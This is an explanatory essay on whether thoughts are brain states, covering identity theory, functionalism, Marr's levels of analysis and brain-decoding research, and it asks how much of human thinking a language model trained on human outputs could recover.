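# Whether thought is a brain state, and what AI trained on human outputs can recover of it

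## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Philosophers of mind disagree about what a thought is. Physicalists hold that everything, including thought, is physical or follows wholly from what is physical. On the most direct version of their view, a thought is a state or process of the brain. Others take a thought to be an abstract functional state that could occur in very different materials, a pattern in a person's behaviour, something that depends partly on the world around the person, or something not wholly physical. Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models on what people write and choose, and these positions bear on whether there is one definite structure behind those outputs for a model to find.

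In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in effect gave a confident yes. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel had suggested that a system built to predict text might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed. Predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) well enough, he said, means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that text has statistical regularities, and that to compress them a system must understand what in the world produces them. Human text comes from people with thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he held that a system could deduce all of these from predicting tokens. He concluded that a model could even work out, "to a pretty decent degree", how a person wiser than anyone in its data would behave.

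Much hangs on the step about compression. Something certainly produces the regularities in human text. It does not follow that a system which captures the regularities has found that very thing, and not some other process that would yield the same text. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has defended a neighbouring claim, that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.)

### How a language model learns from human text

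Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, describe the training of language models as self-supervised prediction: the text supplies its own right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. The usual measure of error for a single token is

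−log p(next token | text so far)

which is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Suppose the text reads "36 + 59 =" and continues with "95". A model that gave "95" a probability of 0.2 has an error of 1.61, in natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.9 the error is 0.11. Training repeats this adjustment over an enormous quantity of text.

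The procedure uses only text, so the writers' thinking can affect the model only through the traces it left in that text, and some of those traces are shallow. Lupyan and colleagues point out that a model needs little more than a count of which words follow which to learn that "morning" often follows "Good". But they argue that a large enough model with enough text learns far more, including the hidden structure that produced the language. By this they mean "the world through human eyes", the perceptual and causal relations that people have built into their vocabularies over generations. This claim is about what people collectively know, and it is weaker than Sutskever's, since a model could acquire the concept of number that English speakers share without adding the way any of them does.

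Prediction is also only the first stage in building the leading systems of 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its current flagship model, lists pre-training, which is the prediction stage, separately from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a high score. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models learn in this way to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, to try different strategies and to recognise their mistakes. A reward for correct sums favours 95, however the model arrives at it, over 85, which a person who forgets to carry would write. When the correct answer differs from what a person would write, such training pushes the model towards the correct answer.

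Even the text from the first stage is no longer all human. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the text corpus at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists synthetic (machine-generated) text among its contents. The question in its pure form therefore concerns a somewhat idealised first stage, in which a learner receives only human outputs (text, speech, choices, response times) and its only task is to predict them.

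### One sum, described in several ways

A person adds 36 and 59 on paper. She starts with the units, where 6 and 9 make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1. In the tens column, 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, so she writes 9 to the left of the 5 and gets 95.

What went on in her was thought, which here means a mental state or act with content. The content is what she was thinking about and what she thought about it, for example that 36 plus 59 is 95. A thought with such a content can be correct or mistaken. If she also had a toothache, that was a sensation, and it makes no sense to ask whether the way it felt was correct. Theories of the mind often explain one of these better than the other, and an argument about pain may not work at all when applied to arithmetic.

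Her thinking included both states and processes. Her belief that 6 and 9 make 15 is a state, which persists even while she is asleep. Calculating is a process, with steps that happen in order and take time. The distinction has divided physicalists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, U. T. Place, who helped found the modern theory in the 1950s, held that conscious experiences are brain processes but refused to extend this to beliefs and desires. He compared those to a car's horsepower, which is a fact about what the car can do, not a part a mechanic could remove. D. M. Armstrong, another founder, identified beliefs and desires with brain states as well.

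The claim that her thought "is" something in her brain can mean two things, which philosophers distinguish using the terms "type" and "token". (These tokens are unrelated to a language model's tokens.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a telegram reading "love and love and love", which contains five word tokens but only two word types, "love" and "and". Token identity is the view that each particular mental event is some particular physical event. On this view, her carrying of the 1 just then was a certain event in her brain. Type identity is the stronger view that each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state, so that carrying a 1 is the same kind of brain event in her tomorrow and in everyone else who carries.

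The difference between token and type identity matters a lot for an AI trained on human outputs, because its data come from many people. If token identity holds and type identity fails, every written sum had a physical cause in somebody's brain, but those causes may have been very different from one another physically. If they were, no single kind of physical mechanism produced all the data.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, supplied the other distinction that the example needs. In his book *Vision* (1982) he separated three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information, and he illustrated them with a cash register. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes, sets the illustration out briefly:

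- The computational level concerns what the system computes. For the cash register this is addition, with its rules: adding zero changes nothing, the order of the numbers makes no difference, and so on.
- The algorithmic level concerns the procedure. The register adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9.
- The implementation level concerns the hardware, which in the register is wires and transistors.

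The woman with her pencil performs the same computation as the register, using the same algorithm on different hardware. Her neighbour might instead round 59 up to 60, add it to 36 to get 96, and subtract 1. He performs the same computation on roughly the same hardware as she does, but with a different algorithm. The levels have no hard boundaries. For example, she keeps the carried 1 in memory instead of writing it above the tens column, and whether that belongs to the algorithm or the implementation depends on how finely we describe the algorithm. So the phrase "the underlying structure" behind an output is incomplete until we specify a level of detail. It then means the inner process that produced the output, described at that level.

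### Determinate and identifiable

Asking whether there is one definite structure for a learner to find raises two questions. The first is whether the structure is determinate, meaning that there is a fact about which one it is, whether or not anybody can discover it. The second is whether it is identifiable, meaning that the available data fix it, up to differences we have declared not to matter. The two are easy to confuse because failing to find a thing looks much like there being no such thing. Two cases show that they are independent.

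Suppose a sealed clock that keeps good time contains either a spring and escapement or a quartz crystal and a small motor. The mechanism is determinate, because there is a fact about which one the clock contains, and a watchmaker could open it and find out. But the mechanism is unidentifiable from the face alone if both kinds would move the hands alike. More data might change this. An observer might learn a good deal by putting the clock next to a strong magnet and watching for errors. Identifiability therefore always depends on both the structure and the data available. Mathematicians have proofs about how much outputs can reveal about the machine that produced them.

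In a grain of table salt, sodium and chlorine ions alternate in every direction. Ignoring flaws in the crystal, anyone who has seen a small corner of it can predict which ion sits at any other place. One person might describe the grain as a lattice of sodium with chlorine in the gaps, and another as a lattice of chlorine with sodium in the gaps. Both descriptions predict every position correctly, and no further fact about the grain favors one over the other, so it is indeterminate which is the real one. The data identify the arrangement completely, provided we declare that the difference between the two descriptions does not matter.

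People might resemble the clock, the salt, or the clock at one level and the salt at another. Hardly anybody doubts that the woman's neurons fired in some definite way as she worked, but theories of thought disagree about whether there is also a fact about which algorithm the firing carried out, or about what exactly she meant by "plus". If she is like the clock, a model that matches her writing may still have the wrong mechanism. At any level where she is like the salt, the model has missed nothing, because there was nothing more to learn.

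### Four grades of recovery

"Recovering" a person's thinking from her outputs can mean more or less, and the sum allows four grades of it.

1. *Same outputs on observed cases.* The learner gives 95 for 36 + 59 and agrees with her on every other sum in the record. A stored list of her past answers would achieve this.
2. *Same responses on all possible cases.* The learner gives what she would give for any sum that anyone might set her, including those she will never see, and including 85 on an occasion when she would drop the carry.
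3. *Same algorithm and representations.* A representation is an inner state that stands for something and that the system uses as standing for it. At this grade the learner works leftwards from the units and has some inner state that stands for the carried ten, which it uses in the next column.
4. *Same physical mechanism.* The learner does all this by the same kind of physical activity as goes on in her brain.

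A finite record alone cannot force a learner from grade 1 to grade 2, because the stored list and the carrying rule both fit every sum in the record and differ only on new sums. The learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

The distance from grade 2 to grade 3 depends on what counts as an output. If the record holds only correct answers, it can't be used to distinguish the woman who carries from the neighbour who rounds up. Their mistakes are more informative, because she writes 85 when she drops the carry and he writes 96 when he forgets to take away the 1. The time each of them needs for different sums could also tell them apart. A learner that has to predict slips and hesitations therefore has more evidence about the algorithm than one that is given only polished work,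 and much published text is polished.

The difference between grades 3 and 4 can be illustrated by a circuit diagram with a box labelled "amplifier". The label doesn't specify whether a valve or a transistor does the amplifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this comparison to explain how one can define a state by its role. A learner at grade 3 has the right boxes with the right connections, and a learner at grade 4 has the valve too. A program that runs on computer chips cannot literally share a mechanism made of neurons, so the most it could attain at grade 4 is a correct model of that mechanism. Some philosophers deny that the physical facts about a system settle which algorithm it runs. If they are right, reaching grade 4 does not guarantee reaching grade 3.

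Sutskever's phrase about understanding the underlying reality does not specify a grade. His argument about the imaginary wise person clearly needs more than grade 1, since such a person has left no record to match. It arguably needs more than grade 2 as well, because perfectly matching the responses of all actual people does not by itself determine what someone unlike any of them would do. To predict that, a learner would have to represent traits such as insight as parts it can recombine, which is closer to grade 3.

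### What philosophers believe

Philosophers do not agree on the nature of mind. The latest survey listed by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, is from 2020. Its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them faculty in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,733 people who answered the question "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?", 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism, 32.1% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and 16.6% gave some other answer.

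That question covers the whole mind, including sensations, so a philosopher who thinks that mental arithmetic is physical but pain is not would probably have answered "non-physicalism". A narrower question, with 1,020 answers, was about consciousness alone. Functionalism drew 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, the identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism (the view that consciousness is present throughout nature) 7.6%, and eliminativism (which denies that consciousness exists) 4.5%.

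Two further questions are more directly about thought, as distinct from sensation. On mental content, 58.1% of 1,514 respondents favoured externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker, and 26.4% favoured internalism. The 717 respondents to the second question, about what gives mental states their content, were more divided. The most popular answer, chosen by 34.7%, was that causal links or biological functions do. Another 15.1% chose the interpretational answer, which ties content to the best way of making sense of a person, and 13.7% took content to be a basic feature that nothing else explains.

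## The view that thoughts are brain states

The identity theory of mind is the view that mental states and processes are identical to states and processes of the brain. Its modern form dates from papers by U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart, published between 1956 and 1959, that dealt mainly with sensations. In the 1960s D. M. Armstrong and David Lewis extended the theory to beliefs and other thoughts by giving a new account of what mental words mean.

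### Identity as a discovery

An obvious objection to the theory is that people can talk about their aches while knowing nothing about brains. Aristotle, who thought the brain cooled the blood, could presumably still report a toothache correctly. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), met the objection by separating two uses of the word "is". In "a square is an equilateral rectangle", it gives a definition, which anyone who understands the words will accept. In "his table is an old packing case", it says what the table is made of, which someone has to find out by looking. Place thought that "consciousness is a process in the brain" resembled the sentence about the table.

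His main comparison was with lightning, which physicists discovered to be a motion of electric charges. The word "lightning" doesn't mean that, and nobody can see the charges however closely they watch a flash, but the lightning and the motion of charges are the same event. Feigl made a similar point in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, he held that the vocabularies of experience and neurophysiology differ in sense but refer to the same things, so they are two systems of concepts for representing one reality.

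Place saw that correlation is not enough to show that two events are really one. The tides vary with the moon's phases, but nobody concludes that a record of tide levels is a record of the moon's phases. He argued that we accept an identity when the scientific description directly explains the everyday observation. We accept that lightning is an electrical discharge because the discharge produces the light that makes a bystander report a flash. The moon acts on the water but has no such direct effect on the person who measures the tide. By this test, to establish that experiences are brain processes, physiologists would have to explain people's reports of their experiences by what was going on in their brains.

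In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) held that sensations are strictly identical to brain processes, so whatever is true of the sensation is true of the brain process. This raises a problem when someone reports a yellowish-orange after-image, because nothing in her brain is yellowish-orange. Smart replied that her report amounts to saying that something is going on in her which is like what goes on when she is awake, with her eyes open, and there is an orange in good light in front of her. He called such a description topic-neutral because it identifies an inner event by its resemblance to what happens in an ordinary situation and leaves open whether the event is physical. On this account, she has an experience of a certain sort, but there is no orange object inside her for physics to explain.

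Smart admitted that he was least confident about this part of his defence, which had to answer the suspicion that sensations have non-physical properties even if they are brain processes. David Chalmers later objected that the phrase "something is going on" is too broad unless one adds that the something is an experience, which reintroduces the mental. The dispute has continued, and Smart (2006) still called the topic-neutral idea "absolutely vital" to the theory, since without it the theorist is left with non-physical properties.

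### From sensations to beliefs

Place left beliefs out of his theory, and nothing said so far about after-images shows that a thought is a brain state. He thought it "fundamentally sound" to analyse knowing, believing and understanding as dispositions to behave, and he brought in brain processes only for what he called an intractable residue of sensations and mental images. On his account, the belief that 6 and 9 make 15 consists in what the woman with the pencil would write or say in various circumstances.

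In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), Armstrong agreed with the behaviourists, who analysed mental concepts in terms of behaviour, that the two are conceptually linked. But he held that mental states cause behaviour. He took a mental state to be a state of the person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour", and he thought science had to determine what that state is. He concluded that it is a physical state of the central nervous system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a robot aeroplane that has to find its way from Melbourne to Sydney. Its designer must put in something that works as a map of south-eastern Australia and something that works as the instruction "go to Sydney". When the wind pushes the aeroplane off course, the two together bring it back. The map functions as a belief and the instruction as a desire, and both are physical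 states of the machine.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explained how everyday words could name brain states that nobody had yet heard of. He imagined a detective who says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and then recounts what each of them did. The listeners know only that X is whoever did what X does in the story, and likewise for Y and Z. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did exactly those things, and that nobody else did, they must conclude that X is Plum.

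Lewis proposed that everyday psychology works like the detective's story. It consists of platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and movements cause one another, and the names of mental states mean whatever plays the parts that the platitudes describe. In symbols, let T[t₁, …, tₙ] be the platitudes joined into one long sentence, where t₁ to tₙ are the mental terms. Put a variable in place of each mental term to get T[x₁, …, xₙ]. The mental states are then the one set of states that makes this formula true:

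(t₁, …, tₙ) = the unique (x₁, …, xₙ) such that T[x₁, …, xₙ]

A set of states that comes close enough will do, because some of the platitudes may be wrong.

This scheme suits thoughts rather well, because it defines them all together. The belief that 6 and 9 make 15 leads the woman to write a 5 and carry a 1 only if she also wants to do the sum and remembers how carrying works. Lewis also did not need to define each of the endlessly many possible beliefs separately, because he took belief to be a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. So the theory does not require a separate patch of tissue for the belief that 36 plus 59 is 95. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the brain may represent the world more like a map than like a list of sentences, in which case single beliefs are pieces of information that one could extract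 from the whole.

### Three arguments for the theory

Smart's argument is one from simplicity, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Science increasingly describes living things, people included, as physical mechanisms.
2. Sensations go together with brain processes, so they are either those processes or something extra that special laws attach to them.
3. Such laws would be very odd. The ultimate laws we know of concern simple constituents, while these would connect an experience to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons.
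4. No philosophical argument compels us to believe in the extra things.
5. Occam's razor tells us not to posit more than we need, so sensations are brain processes.

Feigl called the unwanted extras "nomological danglers" because they would hang loose from the network of scientific law. Smart called his case for rejecting them "largely a confession of faith". He also thought that no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences but experiences cause nothing. Simplicity can settle a choice between theories that explain the same facts equally well. A dualist, who holds that the mind is something over and above the physical, will reply that the identity theory doesn't explain the facts equally well, because it leaves experience unexplained.

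Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, wanted something stronger than a preference for economy. His argument has the form of a short deduction:

1. Mental state M is whatever state occupies causal role R. (This is what the word for M means.)
2. Neural state N occupies causal role R. (This is for physiology to discover.)
3. Therefore M is N.

He compared it with a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is, by definition, the state that setting the combination causes and that lets the lock open when someone pulls it gently. Suppose we take the lock apart and find a row of slotted discs whose slots line up when the combination is set. Then, for these locks, being unlocked is having the slots lined up. The definition and the discovery together imply that the two are one state, so we don't need to appeal to simplicity to identify them.

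Lewis recommended the premise about meaning, without claiming to prove it, because it keeps what is plausible in behaviourism and avoids its worst counterexamples. These include a perfect actor who shows every sign of pain without feeling it, and a totally paralysed person who feels pain but can't show it. He conceded that science was far from establishing which neural states play which roles, so he relied instead on the general hypothesis that physics can in principle explain every physical event. Behaviour is physical, and experiences by definition cause behaviour, so experiences must be among its physical causes, and neural states are the only serious candidates.

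*Problems with Lewis' argument for the identity theory* (2012) sharply criticizes this step, charging that Lewis argues for a weak version of his hypothesis and then uses a strong one. The weak version is that we never *need* anything non-physical to explain a physical event, and the strong version is that nothing non-physical ever *causes* one. The first could be true and the second false, since a non-physical thought might cause a hand movement that the brain was already causing by itself. Lewis had seen this possibility and answered that it would at best give us non-physical experiences that duplicate the physical ones. That seems right if one grants him the definition by causal role, but the argument then depends on a judgement about duplicate causes that his two premises do not state.

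The argument from causal closure states it openly. David Papineau, in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), gave the best-known defence. Applied to thoughts, the argument is this:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. (Where chance is involved, physical causes fix the probabilities.)
2. Thoughts have physical effects.
3. The physical effects of thoughts do not systematically have two separate sufficient causes.
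4. Therefore thoughts are physical.

When the woman writes the 5, her hand moves because muscles contract, and they contract because motor neurons fire, and so on back through her brain. If her calculating also made her hand move, then either it was part of that chain of physical causes or the movement had two complete causes, like the death of a man hit by two fatal bullets at the same instant. Such double causes do occur, but a dualist who accepts the second option needs one for every deliberate act.

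The argument depends most on the premise about sufficient physical causes, which Papineau defended as an empirical finding by tracing its history. In Descartes' physics, the total quantity of motion was constant but its direction could change, which left room for a mind to steer the body. Newtonian physics set no limit on the kinds of force there might be, so scientists could still take vital and mental forces seriously. Physicists established the conservation of energy in the mid-nineteenth century, which restricted such forces without excluding them. Papineau gave most credit to twentieth-century physiology, in which biochemists and neurophysiologists traced the workings of cells in great detail and found no sign of any force that does not also operate in dead matter. Nobody has followed a whole human decision from neuron to neuron, but the failure to find special forces is still evidence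 for the premise, because researchers looked for a long time in the cells where those forces would be expected to act.

One can escape the conclusion by denying that thoughts have physical effects. Some philosophers accept this kind of view about sensations, but it is very hard to accept about thoughts, since it would mean that no one has ever written anything down because of what they were thinking, and that human text contains no effects of human thought. The argument supports the claim that each thought is physical, or at least that nothing non-physical is at work in it, but it does not show that the same kind of thought is the same kind of brain state in everyone.

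### Evidence from damaged, stimulated and scanned brains

Brain damage can take away a very specific thinking ability. In *Cerebral pathways for calculation* (1997), Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen compared two patients who had both become poor at arithmetic after brain injuries. One, injured beneath the cortex on the left side, had lost facts learnt by rote, including multiplication tables, but still understood quantities. The other, injured in the lower part of the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, still knew his rote arithmetic facts but did badly at subtraction and at saying which number lies halfway between two others. Two patients are too few to establish how common such patterns are, but they show that either rote recall or the understanding of quantities can be impaired while the other is preserved.

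Electrical stimulation of the brain can also produce thoughts. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Michel Desmurget and colleagues studied seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the surgeons stimulated certain parietal sites, patients reported a strong intention to move a hand, an arm or a foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed they had actually moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity. The stimulation had therefore caused a specific false belief.

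These findings show that changes in the brain cause changes in thought. A dualist who thinks that mind and brain act on each other can accept this. The details fit less comfortably with this view, because it is hard to see why a non-physical mind should lose the ability to subtract but keep its multiplication tables when a particular piece of tissue dies.

Researchers have also recovered continuous language from brain scans. For *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Jerry Tang and colleagues had three people each listen to 16 hours of spoken stories while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked the oxygen level of the blood in their brains. The researchers trained a model for each person to predict the scan that a given stretch of words would produce. To decode a new scan, the program used a language model to propose continuations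 word by word and kept those whose predicted scans best matched the real one. The fMRI signal is so slow that more than 20 words can influence a single image, and the output was usually a paraphrase. When a participant heard a speaker say that she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". On the test story, the output matched the meaning of the original better than chance would predict at 72% to 82% of time points. The method also worked, though less well, when participants silently told themselves a story.

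In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people with severe paralysis. Imagining saying a word produced activity similar to trying to say it aloud, but weaker. When participants imagined whole sentences, a decoder with a vocabulary of 125,000 words got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong, depending on the person.

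Decoding shows only that a signal correlates with a thought. A decoder can use any signal that varies with the thought. Tang and colleagues used blood oxygen, which no identity theorist takes to be the thought, and much of the decoded text's fluency came from the language model. The activity in the motor cortex may have been a rehearsal of the words of a thought that took place elsewhere.

To establish that a thought is a brain state, one would first have to show that some neural state plays the thought's role. For the carried 1, that state would arise when the units add up to more than 9 and would raise the next digit by one. If experimenters suppressed it at the right moment, the woman should write 85. Nobody has yet done this for a step in a person's written arithmetic. Even a successful experiment would show only that the neural state plays the role. To conclude that it *is* the carrying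 of the 1, one would still need Lewis's premise about meaning, Smart's appeal to simplicity, or the argument from closure.

### Kripke's objection

The early identity theorists all said that the identity was contingent, meaning that it happens to be true but might not have been. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke argued that they had confused whether an identity has to be discovered with whether it could have been false. We had to discover that heat is the motion of molecules, but given that it is, heat could not have been anything else. A rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which it picks out anything. "Benjamin Franklin" is one, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because somebody else might have invented them. Philosophers use the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever the right brain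 state turns out to be, and Kripke's argument against the identity theory can be put in those terms as follows.

1. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both rigid designators.
2. If two rigid designators name the same thing, they could not have named different things. So if pain is C-fibre firing, it is so necessarily.
3. It seems possible to have pain without C-fibre firing, and C-fibre firing without pain.
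4. Nothing explains this appearance away.
5. So the identity is not necessary, and therefore it is false.

Kripke supports step 4 by comparing pain with heat. He said that when we seem to imagine molecules moving without heat, we are really imagining molecular motion that nobody feels as heat, which is possible. The same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

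Lewis rejected step 1. If "pain" means the occupant of a certain causal role, it works like "the inventor of bifocals", and a different state might have occupied that role. He continued to hold in *Reduction of Mind* that mental states are contingently identical to neural ones. It follows that the very state that is pain might not have been pain had its causes and effects been different, which Kripke found absurd.

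Many physicalists since have accepted that the identity is necessary and tried to explain why it seems not to be. On Papineau's account, we have two concepts of the same state. We can think of pain by way of having felt it, or under a description from neuroscience. Reflection alone doesn't take us from one concept to the other, so we can easily imagine one applying without the other, even if both pick out the same state. The apparent possibility of pain without the brain state would then come from our concepts, and would leave open whether the two are distinct. This reply is reasonable, but it only removes a reason for thinking that pain and the brain state are distinct, without adding any reason to think that they are the same.

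Kripke's objection is harder to apply to thought than to pain, because step 4 depends on there being no difference between seeming to be in pain and being in pain. With thought there often is such a difference. The woman may have the impression that she has checked the tens column when she hasn't, and a student may feel that he understands a proof and be wrong. A belief that persists in dreamless sleep doesn't feel like anything. So a physicalist can say of thought what Kripke said of heat, that we imagine the feeling of calculating without the calculation and mistake this for imagining the calculation without its brain state. Some philosophers hold that conscious thinking has a feel of its own, and if they are right, the objection applies to that feel.

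This reply doesn't solve the problem of multiple realisability, which has nothing in particular to do with feelings. It also seems possible for a creature with a quite different brain to carry a 1 when adding, and when we imagine this, we don't seem to be confusing carrying with the feeling of carrying.

### The structure a learner would be looking for

If the identity theory is true, there is a determinate structure behind what people write at grade 4, the physical mechanism. When the woman carried the 1, her carrying it was a particular neural process, whether or not her outputs are enough to identify that process.

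A simulation of a thunderstorm can predict where lightning will strike without passing any current through the air. Similarly, if carrying a 1 is always the same kind of neural event, a program could match everything the woman writes, and every step she takes to get there, without carrying a 1 in the sense that she does.

Lewis would have drawn a less strict conclusion. In 1969, replying to Hilary Putnam, who had raised the problem of multiple realisability, he wrote that a sensible brain-state theorist would expect pain to be one state in people and another in molluscs, and perhaps even one state in Putnam and another in Lewis. His bicycle lock example had already made a similar point, since having the slots in line is being unlocked only *for these locks*. *An Argument for the Identity Theory* also distinguishes an experience from the attribute of having it. The experience is the state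 that occupies the role, and the attribute is being in some state or other that occupies it. Applied to belief, this means a learner could share the attribute of believing that 36 plus 59 is 95 without sharing any neural state with us. It would still need states with nearly the right causes and effects. Lewis's platitudes connect mental states to the senses and to bodily movement, and a learner trained only on text has little of either.

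This leniency makes the choice of population important. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis discussed a madman whose pain has none of the usual causes or effects. Lewis said the madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in people generally. He gave four considerations for choosing the population by which to judge a creature: it should be us, since the concept is ours; it should include the creature; the creature should not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. An AI model is not a human being and belongs to no species, so it is unclear from these considerations how to judge it.

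Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extended the point to belief and desire. He had earlier asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes, but he now called that question too individualistic, because Karl is one human being among others. So even a complete record of one person, including his brain, might not settle what he thinks. Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, argues that if a state's typical role is the role it has in most cases, then on Lewis's theory almost any coherent set of thoughts can be assigned to a person and fit the facts equally well. If Elliott is right, the facts can determine which neural state someone is in without determining which thought it is. A defender of Lewis would have to explain "typical" without counting cases.

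Differences among people also challenge the theory. Tang and colleagues found that a decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. Brains can also reorganise after injury. One response, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to restrict each identity to a species, or even to human beings at a particular time, but each restriction brings type identity closer to mere token identity.

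How much different people's brain states have in common depends on how abstractly we describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to box hedges clipped into peacocks, which have the same shape but different arrangements of twigs inside. An identity theorist can say that everyone who carries a 1 when adding shares a type of brain state, provided that the description leaves out enough neural detail. But the more detail it leaves out, the less specific it is to neurons, and a description that mentions only causes and effects could also be true of a computer.

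## The view that thoughts are functional states

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's kind depends on what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. It can be made of anything that can play that role. Mousetraps are also defined by what they do. One may be a spring on a board and another a box whose door drops shut, so they need not share a chemical composition. If beliefs and calculations are like mousetraps in this respect, the right description of them is more abstract than any neural one and might also fit a computer.

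### Putnam's argument

The argument that made functionalism popular comes from a 1967 paper that Putnam (1975) reprinted as *The nature of mental states*. He treated the identity theory as an empirical hypothesis. If it were true, scientists would have to find a physical-chemical state that occurs in mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that can feel pain whenever they are in pain, and that never occurs in a creature incapable of pain. Putnam admitted that this was possible. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells but have nearly the same structure, so perhaps evolution always arrives at the same brain state for pain too. But the identity theorists of his day made a claim about every mental state, so one exception would refute them. He suggested hunger as a possible exception, and thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some such state differs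 physically between a mammal and an octopus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument in a short form:

1. At least some kinds of mental state are multiply realisable, meaning that they can occur in physically different kinds of system.
2. A mental kind that can occur in several distinct physical kinds is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

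Lewis replied that pain could be a different physical state in each kind of creature, and later defenders of this reply compared pain to temperature. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but in a plasma it is something else, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Physicists still regard temperature as successfully reduced, one kind of system at a time. The functionalist can accept this and still ask what human pain and octopus pain have in common that makes both pain. If the answer is their causal role, then that role defines the kind.

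The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the example of a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Almost anyone can predict that he will dial another 1, because he believes there is an emergency and knows the number to call. A person could have learnt the number, noticed the crash and moved a finger in countless ways, which may have little in common at the level of neurons and muscles. A science that described only those physical events would miss a generalisation that covers them all.

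### A machine with two states

Putnam explained functional states using the machine table, which he borrowed from the theory of computation. A machine table lists the machine's output and next state for every combination of state and input. For example, a machine table could describe a vending machine that sells chocolate bars for 2 euros and takes 1-euro and 2-euro coins.

| | Someone inserts 1 euro | Someone inserts 2 euros |
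|---|---|---|
| **State A** | Release nothing and go to B | Release a bar and stay in A |
| **State B** | Release a bar and go to A | Release a bar and a 1-euro coin, and go to A |

State B is the state of having 1 euro in credit. The table doesn't specify what B is physically. In one machine it may be a lowered lever, and in another a charged capacitor. Being in B is just being in a state that a 1-euro coin causes when the machine is in A, and that makes the next coin release a bar. Block observes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that such a table mentions inputs and outputs explicitly but defines the states only implicitly. We need A to explain B and B to explain A, so we define them together, as Lewis did with mental terms. To say that the machine is in B is to say that there are two states related to coins, bars and each other as the table specifies, and that the machine is in the second.

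A similar table describes the woman adding 36 and 59. Its two states are "nothing carried" and "1 carried", its inputs are pairs of digits, and its outputs are the digits she writes. She starts with nothing carried, so for the pair 6 and 9 she writes 5 and moves to "1 carried". For the pair 3 and 5 she then writes 9, rather than the 8 she would write with nothing carried. Putnam also allowed transitions to have probabilities, so a table can include her mistakes. If she forgets to carry once in fifty sums, the table lists a probability of 0.02 that she stays in "nothing carried" when she should move to "1 carried".

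Putnam's own hypothesis was about pain. He proposed that a creature capable of pain has a certain kind of functional organisation, which would probably include a ranking of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body. It is in pain when it receives certain inputs from those sensors. He added that no part of the creature may itself have this kind of organisation, which prevents a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. He conceded that the hypothesis was vague, though he thought it less vague than the brain-state theory. He also pointed out that a system with a body and a soul could satisfy a machine table, so functionalism does not by itself imply physicalism.

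### Reasoning and the language of thought

The machine table is a poor model of a whole mind. The vending machine is always in exactly one state, whereas the woman believes that 6 and 9 make 15, wants to finish the sum and remembers that she has left the oven on, all at once. A table for her would need a separate entry for every combination of beliefs and desires she could have. It would also not show that the belief that 6 and 9 make 15 has something in common with the belief that 6 and 8 make 14.

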